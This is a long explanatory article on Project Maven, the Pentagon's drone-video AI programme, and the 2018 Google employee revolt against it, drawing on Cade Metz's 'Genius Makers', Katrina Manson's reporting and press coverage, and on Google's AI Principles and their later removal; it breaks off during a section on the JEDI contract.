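# Project Maven and Google's 2018 employee revolt: the account in Cade Metz's "Genius Makers" and what became of Google's promises

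## What was Project Maven, and how does Cade Metz's book tell the story?

Project Maven is a US Department of Defense programme that applies machine learning to military imagery. It began in April 2017 with drone video, and Google joined that September under an 18-month contract. Thousands of Google employees objected in 2018. The company let the contract lapse and published AI Principles that ruled out work on weapons, a rule it has since dropped.

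Cade Metz, a technology reporter at *The New York Times*, tells the story of the revolt in a chapter of *Genius Makers* (2021). The book is a history of neural networks, programs that learn a task from examples instead of following written rules, told through the people who built them. Its central figure is Geoffrey Hinton, the Toronto professor who kept working on neural networks through decades when most of the field had given up on them. In his notes, quoted by the review site Mal Warwick on Books, Metz counts interviews with more than 400 people over eight years of reporting, and more than 100 further interviews for the book. He said on a Weights & Biases podcast, *The Stories Behind the Rise of AI*, that when someone was reluctant to talk, he collected a story from someone else, took it back to the reluctant person and asked what they could add.

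Metz had also covered the Maven dispute as it happened. On 30 May 2018, the Times published *How a Pentagon Contract Became an Identity Crisis for Google* (Shane, Metz and Wakabayashi, 2018), an investigation that drew on internal company emails. Other outlets had already reported parts of the story, including some employees' resignations, but Fortune (2018) credited the three reporters with "considerable new detail and nuance".

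### Drone video and the object detector

During the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, the American military collected more aerial video than its trained analysts could watch. According to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, some drones filmed around the clock and nobody ever looked at the footage. Spy planes and satellites gathered more raw data each day than the Defense Department's whole workforce could analyse in a lifetime, according to an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. Experts from industry and universities had advised the Pentagon to try modern AI first on a narrow problem with plenty of data, where no lives were at stake and an occasional failure would do little harm. The department picked drone video. The later argument among Google's employees and managers was more or less about whether that choice met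 the condition that no lives be at stake.

The idea came from Drew Cukor, a Marine colonel and intelligence officer who ran the project until late 2021. Kraus (2026) recounts its beginnings in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, a review of journalist Katrina Manson's book on Maven. Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defense, liked Cukor's proposal and asked for a demonstration. One of Cukor's colleagues went to San Francisco and paid a start-up $120,000 to train a model on unclassified drone videos. The resulting program was crude, putting a white dot on the screen whenever a certain kind of object appeared, but it impressed Work, who formally approved the project in April 2017. Manson told The Wire China that the founding memo defined the task very narrowly, as bringing machine learning and computer vision to drone video.

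Project Maven's core software is an object detector, a neural network that takes in a frame of video and returns a set of boxes, each with a label such as "vehicle" or "person" and a score that estimates how likely the label is to be right. To train one, people first draw boxes by hand on thousands of frames. The network then produces its own boxes for the same frames, and a program measures how far they are from the hand-drawn ones and slightly shifts each adjustable number in the network to reduce the error. After enough rounds, the network can mark objects in frames that nobody has labelled. Its accuracy depends heavily on the training set. A detector that does well on street photographs may do badly on drone footage, where a person seen from high above can be only a few pixels wide.

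Engineers also have to choose a threshold, the score above which a box appears on the analyst's screen. Raising the threshold removes false boxes, but it also makes the detector miss more of the real vehicles and people. The usual measure of how many boxes are false is precision, the share of all boxes that are correct.

Maven performed poorly at first. The team met Work's deadline of putting AI into the field by the end of 2017 with a trial among special operators in Somalia, but the operators found the software useless and disconnected it. They later tried it again with a contractor's help, and during one live raid an algorithm detected someone hiding in the bushes whom the human screeners had all missed. But more than half of Maven's detections were wrong, Kraus reports from Manson's book. The software still spread to over 60 sites in 2018, including at least eight in Afghanistan.

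Early users mostly fed Maven's detections into whatever program they already used for watching drone video, where an analyst saw them first. Maven labeled people only as "person". Somebody still had to judge whether that person was a fighter or a farmer, and a commander with other intelligence to weigh decided whether to fire. On this description, Maven was a sorting aid, far from a lethal autonomous weapon, which selects and attacks targets without a human making the decision.

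The description is accurate for 2017 and 2018, but it leaves out what the officers wanted the marks for. Manson, in *Inside the rise of Project Maven and AI warfare*, an extract from her book, writes that sorting footage was only the ostensible aim, and that Cukor and his backers meant from the outset to use AI to target people and objects. The human step could also be very brief. After Maven had grown into a full targeting platform, one officer described agreeing with the algorithm's conclusions in rapid succession: "Accept. Accept. Accept." A person still made each decision, but it is hard to say how much judgment that involved.

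### How Google came in

Jim Mattis, the defense secretary, visited Google's headquarters in August 2017. According to the Department of Defense's three-paragraph summary, *Secretary of Defense Jim Mattis visits Google Headquarters*, he met the company's leaders to discuss AI, cloud computing and cyber-security, and told them that the department had to remain a smart user of commercial technology. The summary doesn't mention drones or Maven, so it can't establish that the visit led to the contract, but it shows that the secretary himself was interested in commercial technology some weeks before Google won the work.

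Google received the award in September as a subcontractor to ECS Federal, a company that sells technology services to the government. On paper, Google's business relationship was therefore with ECS, not the Pentagon.

Executives told employees that the Maven contract was worth $9 million, which is trivial for a company of Google's size. Emails that leaked in 2018 showed that people inside the company expected the work to grow to $250 million a year. These figures do not strictly contradict each other, since the first was the price of an initial 18-month contract and the second was a forecast of what might follow. But the forecast was about forty times the initial contract's $6 million a year. Employees who heard only the smaller figure could reasonably take Maven for a minor experiment, when the company was planning to use it to enter a large market. Google's executives also pointed out that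 Amazon and Microsoft were competing for the same work. Fortune was unimpressed by that defence and took the affair as a sign that technology companies could not be relied on to police themselves.

That September, Google staff discussed by email whether and how to announce the award. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford professor who was then chief scientist for AI at Google Cloud, urged colleagues to avoid any mention of AI. In the emails, which Shane and colleagues obtained, she warned that weaponised AI was among the most sensitive subjects in the field and that reporters would use it to damage Google. Her advice was more awkward because she had done as much as almost anyone to make a project like Maven possible. She had led the making of ImageNet, the collection of labelled photographs that researchers used to prove that neural networks could recognise objects. When the Times asked about the email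 in 2018, Li said in a statement that she believed in AI that benefits people, and that working on any project she thought was meant to weaponise AI would be deeply against her principles.

A reader can believe both the email and the statement, because someone who thinks a project is harmless but will look terrible has an honest reason to keep it quiet. The emails do show that people at Google foresaw the objection months before most employees had heard of the contract, and discussed it as a publicity problem.

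### Clarifai, the smaller contractor

Staff at Clarifai, a New York start-up that sold image-recognition software, also had doubts about their company's work on Maven. Clarifai's founder, Matthew Zeiler, came out of the small circle that Metz writes about. According to Built In's *Meet the man who taught computers to see*, he had studied under Hinton in Toronto and interned with Jeff Dean at Google Brain, Google's deep-learning group.

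Zeiler defended the work in Clarifai's *Why We're Part of Project Maven* (2018), a post of 13 June. He wrote that the company was contributing to save the lives of soldiers and civilians, and that it was using the same version of its technology that any developer could get. Two weeks earlier, Shane and colleagues had acknowledged a similar benefit, writing that better analysis of drone imagery could reduce civilian casualties by helping operators find and recognise terrorists. The argument is serious, but it contradicts the claim that Maven was only about sorting footage, because software can spare bystanders in a strike only if it has some influence on whom the strike hits.

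Liz O'Sullivan, who worked at Clarifai, pressed this point in an open letter to Zeiler on behalf of worried colleagues. In the letter, which the university magazine UNC Alumni later quoted, she asked whether any private company could even know if its object recognition would end up on drones able to kill "without a human in the loop". A company that supplies a component does not see the system that others build around it. O'Sullivan had also asked Zeiler to sign a pledge by AI researchers never to contribute to lethal autonomous weapons. In her account for the ACLU, the American civil liberties group, she writes that his response was not at all what she expected, and that she quit on moral grounds. *Is Ethical A.I. Even Possible?*, Metz's article about the episode for his newspaper, opened with Clarifai's assurances about saving lives and Zeiler's promise of a new manager to keep every project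 ethically sound.

### "Weaponization" as a source

*Genius Makers* covers Maven in "Weaponization", the sixteenth of its twenty-one chapters and part of "Turmoil", the third of its four parts. The chapter's heading includes the quotation "You probably heard Elon Musk and his comment about AI causing WW3." Earlier chapters in "Turmoil" cover faked images, China's ambitions and racial bias in image recognition, and the chapter after "Weaponization" covers Facebook's failure to contain false news. Victor Norman's review for a journal of science and Christian faith describes "Turmoil" as the part where the researchers begin to see the shortcomings and dangers of what they have made, and gives the government's approach to Google as one of several examples. Gilbey (2021), in another review, observed that Metz arranges the book more by theme than by date.

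Maven looks less like a sudden scandal in the book than it did in the newspapers of 2018, because Metz has prepared for it. In his first chapter, the US Navy pays for the Perceptron, the neural network that Frank Rosenblatt demonstrated in 1958. Soon afterwards the Air Force gives Rosenblatt's laboratory a contract in the hope of identifying targets in aerial photographs. Metz mentions this in half a sentence, but it is nearly the same task as Maven's, more than fifty years earlier. Later in the book, the founders of DeepMind, the London laboratory that Google bought in 2014, insist as a condition of sale that nobody use their technology for military purposes. So when Google took the Maven contract, it was already bound by a promise against military work, but that promise covered only DeepMind's technology.

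Metz's access mainly adds this background to the 2018 reporting, which relied on leaked emails and on employees speaking in the middle of the dispute. He had known many of the researchers for years and could compare what they did about Maven with what they had said and wanted earlier. But Metz also worked on the Times investigation, so the book is not an independent check on it. Where the two agree, they are closer to one source than two.

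Focusing on researchers also has a drawback. Mal Warwick on Books counts sixty-one people in the book's list of "Players" and seven who carry the story, all male AI researchers. That focus leaves little room for the officers who commissioned Maven and the analysts who had to use it, and even less for people living under the drones. Metz also deliberately avoids verdicts. "My aim is not to judge", he said on the podcast, and he was pleased that two readers had drawn opposite conclusions about his view of human-level AI. Most reviewers enjoyed the book. The *Financial Times*, in an extract that Book Marks' *Genius Makers* reproduces, praised the research but complained that Metz hardly explored some of the most contentious issues in the depth they deserved and left the top researchers' ambitions largely unchallenged. That complaint was about the whole book, not Maven in particular, but Metz's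 restraint matters more in a dispute over weapons, where readers would like to know which side had its facts right.

In 2021, people without a security clearance could not get some of those facts. The Intercept (2019) reported that the Pentagon was withholding Maven's records from requests under the Freedom of Information Act, the law that gives the public access to government files, and the programme's budget is still secret. Manson needed hundreds of interviews to learn what the records would have shown, and her book came out five years after Metz's. Her reporting showed that Google's algorithms supported Maven's work in Afghanistan until the contract ended in 2019, despite the protests. The Maven team then kept using the algorithms while another company maintained the code, until Apple bought that company in early 2020 and stopped the work.

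Metz could not have foreseen the scale either. His book came out in 2021, a year before Maven was used in a major war. Every branch of the American military now uses Maven Smart System, the platform that grew out of the project. An official told Manson that computer vision had raised the number of targets the United States could hit in a day from under a hundred to a thousand. With large language models added, that number is five thousand.

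## How did employees get Google to give up the contract?

Most Google employees learned about the Maven contract in late February 2018, about five months after the company won it. Several senior engineers had known earlier and were already objecting internally, according to *Inside Google's Civil War* (Kowitt, 2019), a Fortune investigation that drew on interviews with 32 current and former employees. Then Liz Fong-Jones, a Google engineer, called attention to Maven in an internal blog post, and more employees became worried. Colleagues who saw the post described it to the New York Times Magazine, in a passage that the AI Now Institute reproduces.

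News of the contract became public on 6 March 2018, when Conger and Cameron reported it for the technology site Gizmodo in *Google Is Helping the Pentagon Build AI for Drones*. A Google spokesperson told them that the company was supplying interfaces to TensorFlow, its free toolkit for building neural networks, for use on unclassified data. The spokesperson said the software flagged images for a human to review and was "for non-offensive uses only". The same day, The Intercept's *Google Is Quietly Providing AI Technology for Drone Strike Targeting* (2018) described the aim as better targeting of bombing strikes.

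Google's customs helped the protest. Anyone could question the executives at TGIF, the weekly all-hands meeting. In March, one employee said she had left a job at the Defense Department to avoid contributing to military technology, and asked how she could let management know that this was not okay. Sergey Brin, Google's co-founder, told her that being able to ask the question there was itself a powerful voice. His answer did not satisfy many people. The organisers made sure somebody asked about Maven every week, and they handed out stickers, made mocking memes and kept a count of colleagues who quit over the project.

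### The 2018 letter

The organisers also wrote to Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, and someone leaked the letter to *The New York Times*. Some 3,000 employees had signed it when it became public on 4 April. Global News' *Google employees ask tech giant to pull out of Pentagon AI project* printed the full text, which ends with two demands. The first is "Cancel this project immediately." The second is that Google "draft, publicize and enforce" a clear policy stating that "neither Google nor ...".

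The second demand is much broader. It has no end date and would apply to contractors as well as Google. "Warfare technology" also seems to cover more than weapons, since the letter calls it unacceptable to help the government with military surveillance. So a promise not to build weapons would meet only part of what the signatories asked for.

The employees gave both moral and commercial reasons. They wrote that Google could not hand responsibility for its technology to third parties, and that Microsoft and Amazon also taking part did not make the project any less risky for Google, given its history and its motto, "don't be evil". They also warned that Maven would damage Google's brand and its ability to compete for talent, which was close to a threat because they were part of that talent.

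### The debate of 11 April

Management held three town halls on the ethics of AI. The Times investigation by Shane and colleagues described a debate on 11 April in which Diane Greene, the head of Google Cloud, defended the contract and Meredith Whittaker, who led Google's Open Research group, opposed it. Greene argued that Maven was small and that its purpose was not lethal. The letter quotes her earlier assurance to employees that the technology would not "operate or fly drones" or "be used to launch weapons". Whittaker argued that nobody could draw a firm line between analysing images and choosing targets.

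Greene and Whittaker disagreed mainly about how to judge a component. Greene judged it by what it did directly, and by that test she was right, because an object detector draws boxes around objects and doesn't fire weapons. Whittaker judged it by the decisions it could feed. The same detector can help an analyst skip an empty hour of video or help an officer pick a truck as a target, without any change to Google's code. Wakabayashi and Shane (2018) reported in *Google will not renew Pentagon contract that upset employees* that some drone crews already relied on this kind of analysis to identify people for missile strikes.

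Evidence that has emerged since favours Whittaker. The strongest is Manson's finding that Maven's founders wanted targeting from the outset, but some of the evidence was in Google's own emails. According to Quartz's *Google reportedly pitched the US Pentagon a Google-Earth-like AI surveillance tool*, emails between managers described a system that would let a user click on a building to see everything associated with it, and follow vehicles, people and crowds across a whole city in nearly real time. The same emails put the contract at $15 million or more, although executives had told staff it was worth $9 million. Employees who listened to Greene in April had not seen any of this evidence.

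Google also defended itself by saying that TensorFlow was open-source software, which the Pentagon could use whether or not Google took its money. Conger, interviewed on the public radio programme On the Media, called this "a little bit of a red herring". Google had accepted a contract worth millions of dollars and was providing technical support to make the software work, not just letting the Defense Department download it. The defence is also hard to reconcile with the forecast, in the leaked emails, of $250 million a year, since the Pentagon would have no reason to pay that much for software it could get free.

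Brin defended the work on different grounds at another company meeting. According to the Times investigation, he thought it was better for peace if the world's militaries had ties to international companies such as Google than if they relied only on nationalistic defence contractors. His argument has some merit, since a company with staff and customers in many countries has more reasons to be careful than one that sells only to its own government. But it holds only if the company is willing to refuse some of its military customer's requests, and in the spring of 2018 the pressure to refuse was coming from the employees. Google's international character also made Maven harder to defend inside the company. Kowitt heard that appeals to "our" military did not always persuade employees in other countries.

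The hardest argument for the protesters to answer was that the software would save lives, including civilians' lives. Google had made this argument in a statement in April, and Clarifai made it too. One Google engineer who had opposed the contract was unimpressed: "People always say it will save lives. And they don't really specify how." Kraus, who quotes her from Manson's book, thinks her complaint is easy to dispute if taken literally, but that the net effect on civilian deaths is unclear because faster targeting may also tempt commanders to order more strikes.

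A member of the Maven team later blamed Google's resistance to the project for civilian deaths. During the withdrawal from Kabul in 2021, an American drone strike that did not use Maven killed ten Afghan civilians. The team member wrote on LinkedIn that they would have lived if the effort to put AI on drone video had not been delayed. This claim rests on a guess about what the software would have shown and what the officers would then have done. Google's algorithms also stayed in use after Google left, until early 2020, so it is hard to say how much delay the protest caused.

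### Resignations, and the announcement of 1 June

By the middle of May the debate had not changed Google's position, and about a dozen employees were resigning. Gizmodo Australia's *Google Employees Resign in Protest Against Pentagon Contract* (2018) described these as the first known mass resignations at Google over a business decision. Some objected to any role for algorithms in potentially lethal work. Others were angrier about the behaviour of executives, because management had promised an update on its ethics policy within weeks and none had appeared. Several wrote down their reasons, and colleagues collected these accounts in a shared internal document. One employee had realised that they could no longer in good faith recommend that anyone join Google, and asked why they were still there themselves.

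Laura Nolan, an engineer in Ireland, also quit. She told Kowitt that the contract was "such a betrayal", and that her own work would have enabled later stages of Maven. Her resignation, unlike a signature on a petition, deprived Google of the kind of engineer it needed to expand the project.

Nearly 4,000 employees had signed the letter by mid-May, more than 4,600 by 1 June, and eventually almost 5,000. Sources disagree on how many resigned. Reuters' *Google to not renew contract with the US military for Project Maven* (2018) reported at least 13, close to Gizmodo's figure, while Tarnoff (2018), in *Tech Workers Versus the Pentagon*, an article for the socialist magazine Jacobin, wrote that "dozens" had. The lower number is more likely to be right because several newsrooms arrived at it.

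The employees also had support from outside Google. More than 90 academics released an open letter calling on the company to end its work on Maven and to back a treaty against autonomous weapons, and by June more than 700 had signed it. Stanford CIS's *Google Employees Resign in Protest Against Pentagon Contract* names three of the letter's writers: Peter Asaro and Lucy Suchman, who had both testified on such weapons at the United Nations, and Lilly Irani, a professor who had once worked at Google. ICRAC's *Open Letter in Support of Google Employees and Tech Workers* answered the open-source defence by pointing out that Google was supplying engineers too. The Tech Workers Coalition, a group of activists from across the industry, had less success with its own petition. Eaves (2018), in *Tech workers revolt*, found 199 signatures on it at the end of April, against a target of 200.

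Inside Google, more than 700 people had joined an online group called Maven Conscientious Objectors, and some were planning a public rally in San Francisco in July, during a Google conference. The Times published its investigation on 30 May. The Intercept followed a day later with more detail about the money Google hoped to make.

On Friday 1 June, Greene told Google Cloud staff at their weekly business meeting that the Maven contract would run until it expired in March 2019 and that there would be no follow-up contract. According to the Gizmodo report quoted in Boing Boing's *Citing bad publicity and internal dissent, Google announces it won't renew contract* (2018), she said Google would not choose to pursue Maven now because the backlash had been terrible for the company. She added that Google had made the original decision when it was seeking military work more aggressively.

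Greene's announcement met the first demand only in part. The letter had asked Google to cancel the contract immediately, but Google kept working on the project for another nine months. On the second demand, several people with knowledge of the decision told The Intercept that the company had not committed to refusing other military AI contracts. Greene said written principles would follow the next week.

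### Why the pressure worked

A dozen resignations is a small number for a company of Google's size, and the nearly 5,000 signatures came from roughly one employee in twenty. Haydn Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge, tried to explain why so few people could win. In *Activism by the AI Community* (2020), he treats the dispute as bargaining, in which each side's power depends on how much it can hurt the other by refusing to agree and how well it can bear its own losses.

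Employers could not easily replace AI researchers in 2018. Estimates of their number worldwide ranged from about 22,000 to 300,000, depending on who counted as one, and specialists with little or no industry experience could earn between $300,000 and $500,000 a year. The Maven contract, initially worth $6 million a year, would have paid for twelve to twenty of them. An engineer who left could easily find an equally good job elsewhere, so quitting hurt the employee much less than it hurt Google. Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, said in a 2019 interview quoted by Belfield that the best thing AI researchers could do was "vote with their feet".

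Belfield also argues that the kind of business a company runs matters. Google depends on the public's willingness to use its services, so bad publicity hurts it more than it hurts a firm such as Palantir, which sells data-analysis software to a few large clients. The leaks therefore helped the protesters, because every email that reached a newspaper brought Google more bad publicity over a contract that was still bringing in very little money.

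It also mattered that AI researchers had attended the same few conferences for years and shared many ideas about responsible work. Belfield describes them as an "epistemic community", a network of experts whose common beliefs and recognised knowledge give them influence over policy. Such groups are most persuasive before the rules are settled, and in the spring of 2018 Google had no written policy on military AI.

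Belfield's explanation fits Maven well, but it was developed afterward with the successes in view, so it should be tested against a protest that failed. In 2018 some Microsoft employees called on the company to drop its bid for JEDI, a very large Pentagon contract for cloud computing. Microsoft bid anyway, and won in October 2019. Its AI engineers were presumably about as scarce as Google's, so scarcity alone can't have been enough to make a protest succeed. Microsoft had also announced its bid and argued for it in public, whereas Google's employees felt that their company had hidden Maven from them and had hired them on the promise of being a different sort of company.

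Pichai played down the pressure. "We don't run the company by referendum", he said at a Times conference later in 2018, adding that he had listened to the people who worked on building AI. This doesn't rule out employee pressure, because Wakabayashi and Shane had reported that many of Google's top AI researchers were especially worried that the contract was a first step towards advanced weapons. If Pichai gave their opinion extra weight, he was responding to the employees who would have been hardest to replace, as Belfield's account would predict. Greene's remark about the backlash suggests that publicity mattered at least as much.

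Belfield left open how long this leverage would last. Universities were training more specialists, but demand might grow just as fast. A move from research to routine engineering, which needs less rare skills, might shift the balance only slightly. Google later took away one of the employees' advantages. Laura Nolan told Fortune in 2026 that the company had learned from Maven to crack down on internal communication, and had closed many of its mailing lists and its internal social network. *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026; the reporter, Beatrice Nolan, shares the engineer's surname) also blames layoffs for the weaker position of employees who objected to a new Pentagon deal that spring.

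### Did the protesters speak for AI professionals?

Google answered that the activists were a small but vocal group. The best evidence on the wider profession comes from a survey by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. *"Cool Projects" or "Expanding the Efficiency of the Murderous American War Machine?"* (Aiken, Kagan and Page, 2020) reports the results. Between March and May 2020, the researchers emailed about 4,000 people with AI skills at American AI companies and got 160 responses. Of the 140 who said how they felt about working on Pentagon-funded AI projects, 38 percent were positive, nearly 40 percent neutral and less than a quarter negative.

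The answers varied a good deal with the purpose of the work. Aiken and colleagues gave each respondent one of several imaginary contracts and asked whether they would work on it. 86 percent were willing to help predict extreme weather for American disaster relief, compared with 42 percent for headsets that would make American soldiers more effective in battle. When they imagined their employer bidding for a battlefield project, respondents most often said they would avoid working on it, and very few said they would resign or protest in public.

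These figures are weak evidence. Only four percent of the people invited by email took part, and Aiken and colleagues acknowledge that those who didn't may have felt differently about the military. Just 19 people considered the American battlefield contract, so "42 percent" means eight people. However, a larger survey of 1,178 software engineers, which the research organisation RAND ran between December 2020 and April 2021, had broadly similar results. ExecutiveGov (2022) reports that at least a third of the respondents at three large software companies felt uncomfortable with lethal uses of AI. CSET's *DOD and the U.S. Tech Sector Relationship* compares the two surveys and concludes that most people in both were willing to work on Defense Department projects.

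So the signatories were probably a minority even among AI specialists, though their unease about lethal uses was common. They did not need a majority. If a quarter of a company's scarcest staff object strongly and most of the others have no firm view, management has a lot to lose by going ahead, and few employees will mind if it stops. But a more determined management can also overrule a workforce that is largely neutral.

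### Maven without Google

Belfield suggests thinking of the employees as "veto players", people whose agreement is necessary before a policy can change. Google's managers and the Pentagon had apparently thought that only the two of them had to agree, but they turned out to need the employees' agreement too. The employees could veto Google's participation in Maven, but not the project itself.

Google did not withdraw completely. In March 2019 Kent Walker, Google's senior vice president for global affairs, told staff in an email obtained by The Intercept (2019) that another technology firm would take over the work and run some of it on Google's ordinary cloud servers. Walker did not name the firm, but wrote that Google's internal ethics review had approved it. Google had also worked closely with the Defense Department on the handover.

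The larger beneficiary was Palantir. In 2018 Cukor, Maven's chief, began working with several organisations on a single platform to display the drone video, the algorithm's detections and other data. Palantir's prototype largely won, and became Maven Smart System. Palantir's business with the Pentagon had been winding down, and a member of the Maven team told Manson that the project "brought Palantir back to life". Amazon and Microsoft also supplied Maven. Companies with less exposure to public opinion, or less fear of their own staff, could take the work that Google gave up.

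In 2020 the Army's 18th Airborne Corps began testing the platform for targeting. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the corps used it to send Ukrainian forces the locations of possible targets, which American officers called "points of interest" to avoid appearing to have joined the war. They sent 70 on some days and 267 on the busiest day. General Chris Donahue, who commanded the corps, later agreed wholeheartedly that Maven was a weapons system. NATO acquired its own version in the spring of 2025. Kraus recounts reports that the American military used Maven's software in the first half of 2026 in the war against Iran and in the capture of Venezuela's president.

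In these uses, a person still approves each target. The protesters also feared, as Conger explained on the radio in 2018, a chain of events that would end with a computer deciding whether to take a human life. Manson learned of at least two secret American systems, one for the air and one for the water, that could find, select and kill targets entirely on their own. The military intends to use them to defend Taiwan. Some of its work on autonomous weapons has been independent of Maven, so it would be wrong to trace both systems to the project Google joined.

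## What did the 2018 AI Principles forbid, and did Google keep to them until 2025?

Sundar Pichai published Google's AI Principles on 7 June 2018, six days after Greene told her staff that the company would not renew the Maven contract. A committee of nine employees had drafted them, according to an internal email described by Dave, a Reuters reporter. Much of Pichai's post sets out seven objectives, such as avoiding unfair bias and protecting privacy, which Google could fall short of without breaking a promise. Near the end, Google made firmer commitments, listing four areas in which it would not "design or deploy" AI.

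### The four exclusions

The first item on Google's list of exclusions was technologies that cause or are likely to cause overall harm, but it allowed exceptions. Where there was a material risk of harm, Google would go ahead only if it believed that the benefits substantially outweighed the risks. Google would make that judgment itself, so the exclusion could stop only projects that its own managers thought were not worth the harm.

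The weapons clause is stricter. It covers weapons and any other technology whose "principal purpose or implementation" is to injure people or to "directly facilitate" injury, and it has no exception for benefits. Google therefore could not justify building a weapon by arguing it would save more lives than it took. Peter Asaro, one of the academics behind the open letter against Maven, called this pledge "really strong" in an interview quoted in Stanford CIS's *Google just released a set of ethical principles*.

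Asaro was less happy with the surveillance clause, which rules out technologies that gather or use information for surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms". He asked who dictates the norm, given how much standards differ around the world. In Stanford CIS's *Google Renounces AI Weapons; Will Still Work With Military*, he added that governments still dispute the norms on espionage, mass surveillance and drone surveillance. It is hard to show that anyone has violated a norm on filming a foreign city from the air, for example, if countries have never agreed on one.

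The last exclusion covers technologies "whose purpose contravenes widely accepted principles of international law and human rights". Hardly anyone designs a product to break international law. A face-detection service sold to any customer has an innocent purpose, even if one customer uses it to track a persecuted minority.

All four exclusions apply only to AI, so Google could rent storage and computing power to an army without breaching them. Google also wrote that it would continue to work with governments and the military "in many other areas", including cybersecurity, training, military recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue. It promised to actively look for more work of this kind. The same day, Greene (2018) told customers in *Incorporating Google’s AI Principles into Google Cloud* that Google would not support AI for "weaponized systems" but would do everything else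 it could for the military.

This was much less than the employees had asked for. Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *Google introduces 'Artificial Intelligence principles' that prohibit its use in weapons* (2018) recalls that their letter sought an enforced policy that Google and its contractors would never build warfare technology. Google gave them a public policy and a ban on AI weapons. It didn't renounce other military work, such as recruiting and training soldiers, which also helps an army fight. Pichai's post doesn't mention contractors or promise that the policy would be permanent, and it speaks of "a willingness to adapt our approach as we learn over time". EPIC's *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025) records that Google removed the exclusions in February 2025.

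Opinion outside the company was divided. Kelleher's (2018) report on the announcement was headlined *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence*, while Ryan Calo, a technology law professor, thought it meaningful that Google had clearly renounced violence and totalitarian surveillance.

### Would the weapons clause have stopped Maven?

If a manager had brought the Maven contract to a Google reviewer in July 2018, the reviewer would have had to decide whether an object detector, which is not a weapon, was one of the "other technologies" in the clause. That depends first on its principal purpose. Greene's post described the contract as "low-res object identification" and said the overarching intent was to save lives. Maven would pass on that description. But Manson later found that Cukor and his backers at the Pentagon had wanted targeting from the outset, and Maven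 would probably fail on their view of the project. The clause doesn't specify whether the supplier's purpose or the customer's counts.

The word "principal" is also hard to apply. Analysts might use a detector for nineteen hours to skip empty footage and for one hour to find a man whom a drone then kills. Its principal purpose is sorting video if we go by hours of use, but the officers who paid for it might care mostly about the hour spent finding the man.

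The words "or implementation" refer to what people actually do with the technology, so Wakabayashi and Shane's reporting on drone crews' use of such analysis in missile strikes would count against Maven. But the clause also requires that the technology "directly" facilitate injury, and after Maven drew a box on the screen, an analyst and a commander each had to make a judgment before anyone fired a missile. Greene and Whittaker could therefore have read the clause and still disagreed as they had in April.

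According to The Verge's *Google pledges not to develop AI weapons*, a company representative said Google would likely not have become involved in Maven if it had already had the principles. The article noted that the text hypothetically permitted Maven as a "non-offensive" use, but the representative considered the project too close for comfort. An unnamed official was more definite, telling Dave that Google would not have joined, because the work came too close to weaponry.

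In 2018 Google interpreted its rule more strictly than the wording required. The employees benefited from that interpretation, but a different manager, more sympathetic to the Pentagon, could have accepted another project like Maven under the same clause.

Google did not apply the stricter reading to the contract it already had. Greene wrote that Google Cloud "honors its contracts" and would fulfil its remaining obligations in a way consistent with the principles. But if the work was too close to weaponry to accept, it is hard to see why Google could continue it for nine more months. Google did not clearly break the principles as written, since a literal reading may allow Maven, but it fell short of its own interpretation of them.

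### Enforcement

Pichai's post mentions no outside auditor, no publication of decisions and no penalty for a breach. According to Dave, Google reserved the right to block applications that violated the principles, but an official admitted that enforcement would be difficult. The company could not track every use of its tools, some of which people could download free and run privately. Greene also acknowledged that Google could not control every downstream use.

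Google's own staff did the reviewing. A Google Cloud presentation lists reviews of customers' AI use cases and of products in development. The reviewers had some criteria, which were still on Google's principles page in April 2024. They had to consider how easily a technology could be adapted to a harmful use, how unique it was and how large its effects would be. They also had to consider whether Google was supplying a general-purpose tool, integrating tools for a customer or building something custom. These criteria give a better reason for refusing Maven than the weapons clause does, because a detector for drone video is easy to adapt to targeting and Google's engineers were helping to make it work. But Google set no threshold beyond which it had to refuse a project.

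Kent Walker's leaked email mentioned one of the few decisions that outsiders learned about, the approval of cloud hosting for Google's successor on Maven. Without published rulings, nobody outside the company can count the projects it turned down. Google may have refused a good deal of military work without getting any credit for it, but it could also approve a doubtful project without having to explain why. Asaro had said in June 2018 that how the company enacted the principles would matter more than the statement itself, but the public had very little information about how it did so.

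### DeepMind's separate promises

DeepMind's leaders had obtained a broader promise than the AI Principles when Google bought the London laboratory in 2014. According to TIME, Google agreed never to use DeepMind's technology for military or surveillance purposes. This reported term applied whether or not a product's principal purpose was to cause injury, so it would have ruled out using DeepMind's technology in a military payroll program as well as in a missile.

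DeepMind's leaders also hoped that an independent ethics board would oversee such uses. The board met only once, and Google soon replaced it with the AI Principles, which allow sales to armies. DeepMind's leaders sought more autonomy but failed to get it in 2021, and two years later Google merged the laboratory with Google Brain. Google then bundled DeepMind's technology into its cloud software and sold it to governments and militaries, including Israel's Ministry of Defense. A DeepMind employee told TIME that the choice was no longer really DeepMind's. If the 2014 term was as broad as reported, Google broke it, but the public has never seen its wording, which could include unreported exceptions.

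The other promise was a public pledge that the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technology, announced in Stockholm on 18 July 2018. Its signatories promised not to help anyone develop, make, trade or use lethal autonomous weapons, and not to support such work. More than 160 organisations and 2,400 individuals had signed by then, according to the Future of Life Institute (2018). DeepMind signed as an organisation. Its founders Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman signed as individuals, as did Jeff Dean, who led Google's AI research, and Meredith Whittaker. Google itself is not among the organisations listed under the Future of Life Institute's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Pledge*.

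The pledge is narrower than the weapons clause because it applies only to lethal autonomous weapons, so Maven, where people made the decisions, would fall outside it. It is also broader, because signatories promise not to "support" such weapons, whereas Google promised only not to design or deploy AI for them. Someone who improves a general-purpose model might be supporting an autonomous weapon if an army later installs the model in one. The signatories did not need to settle that question before 2025, because there was no public evidence that such a weapon used Google's technology. Neither the pledge nor the AI Principles has an enforcement mechanism.

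### JEDI and JWCC

The first large test of the AI Principles came within four months. The Pentagon was taking bids for the Joint Enterprise Defense Infrastructure (JEDI), a contract to store its data that could last ten years and be worth $10 billion. In June, Google told The Verge it would continue to pursue the parts of the contract that fitted its new rules, but on 8 October it said it would not bid.

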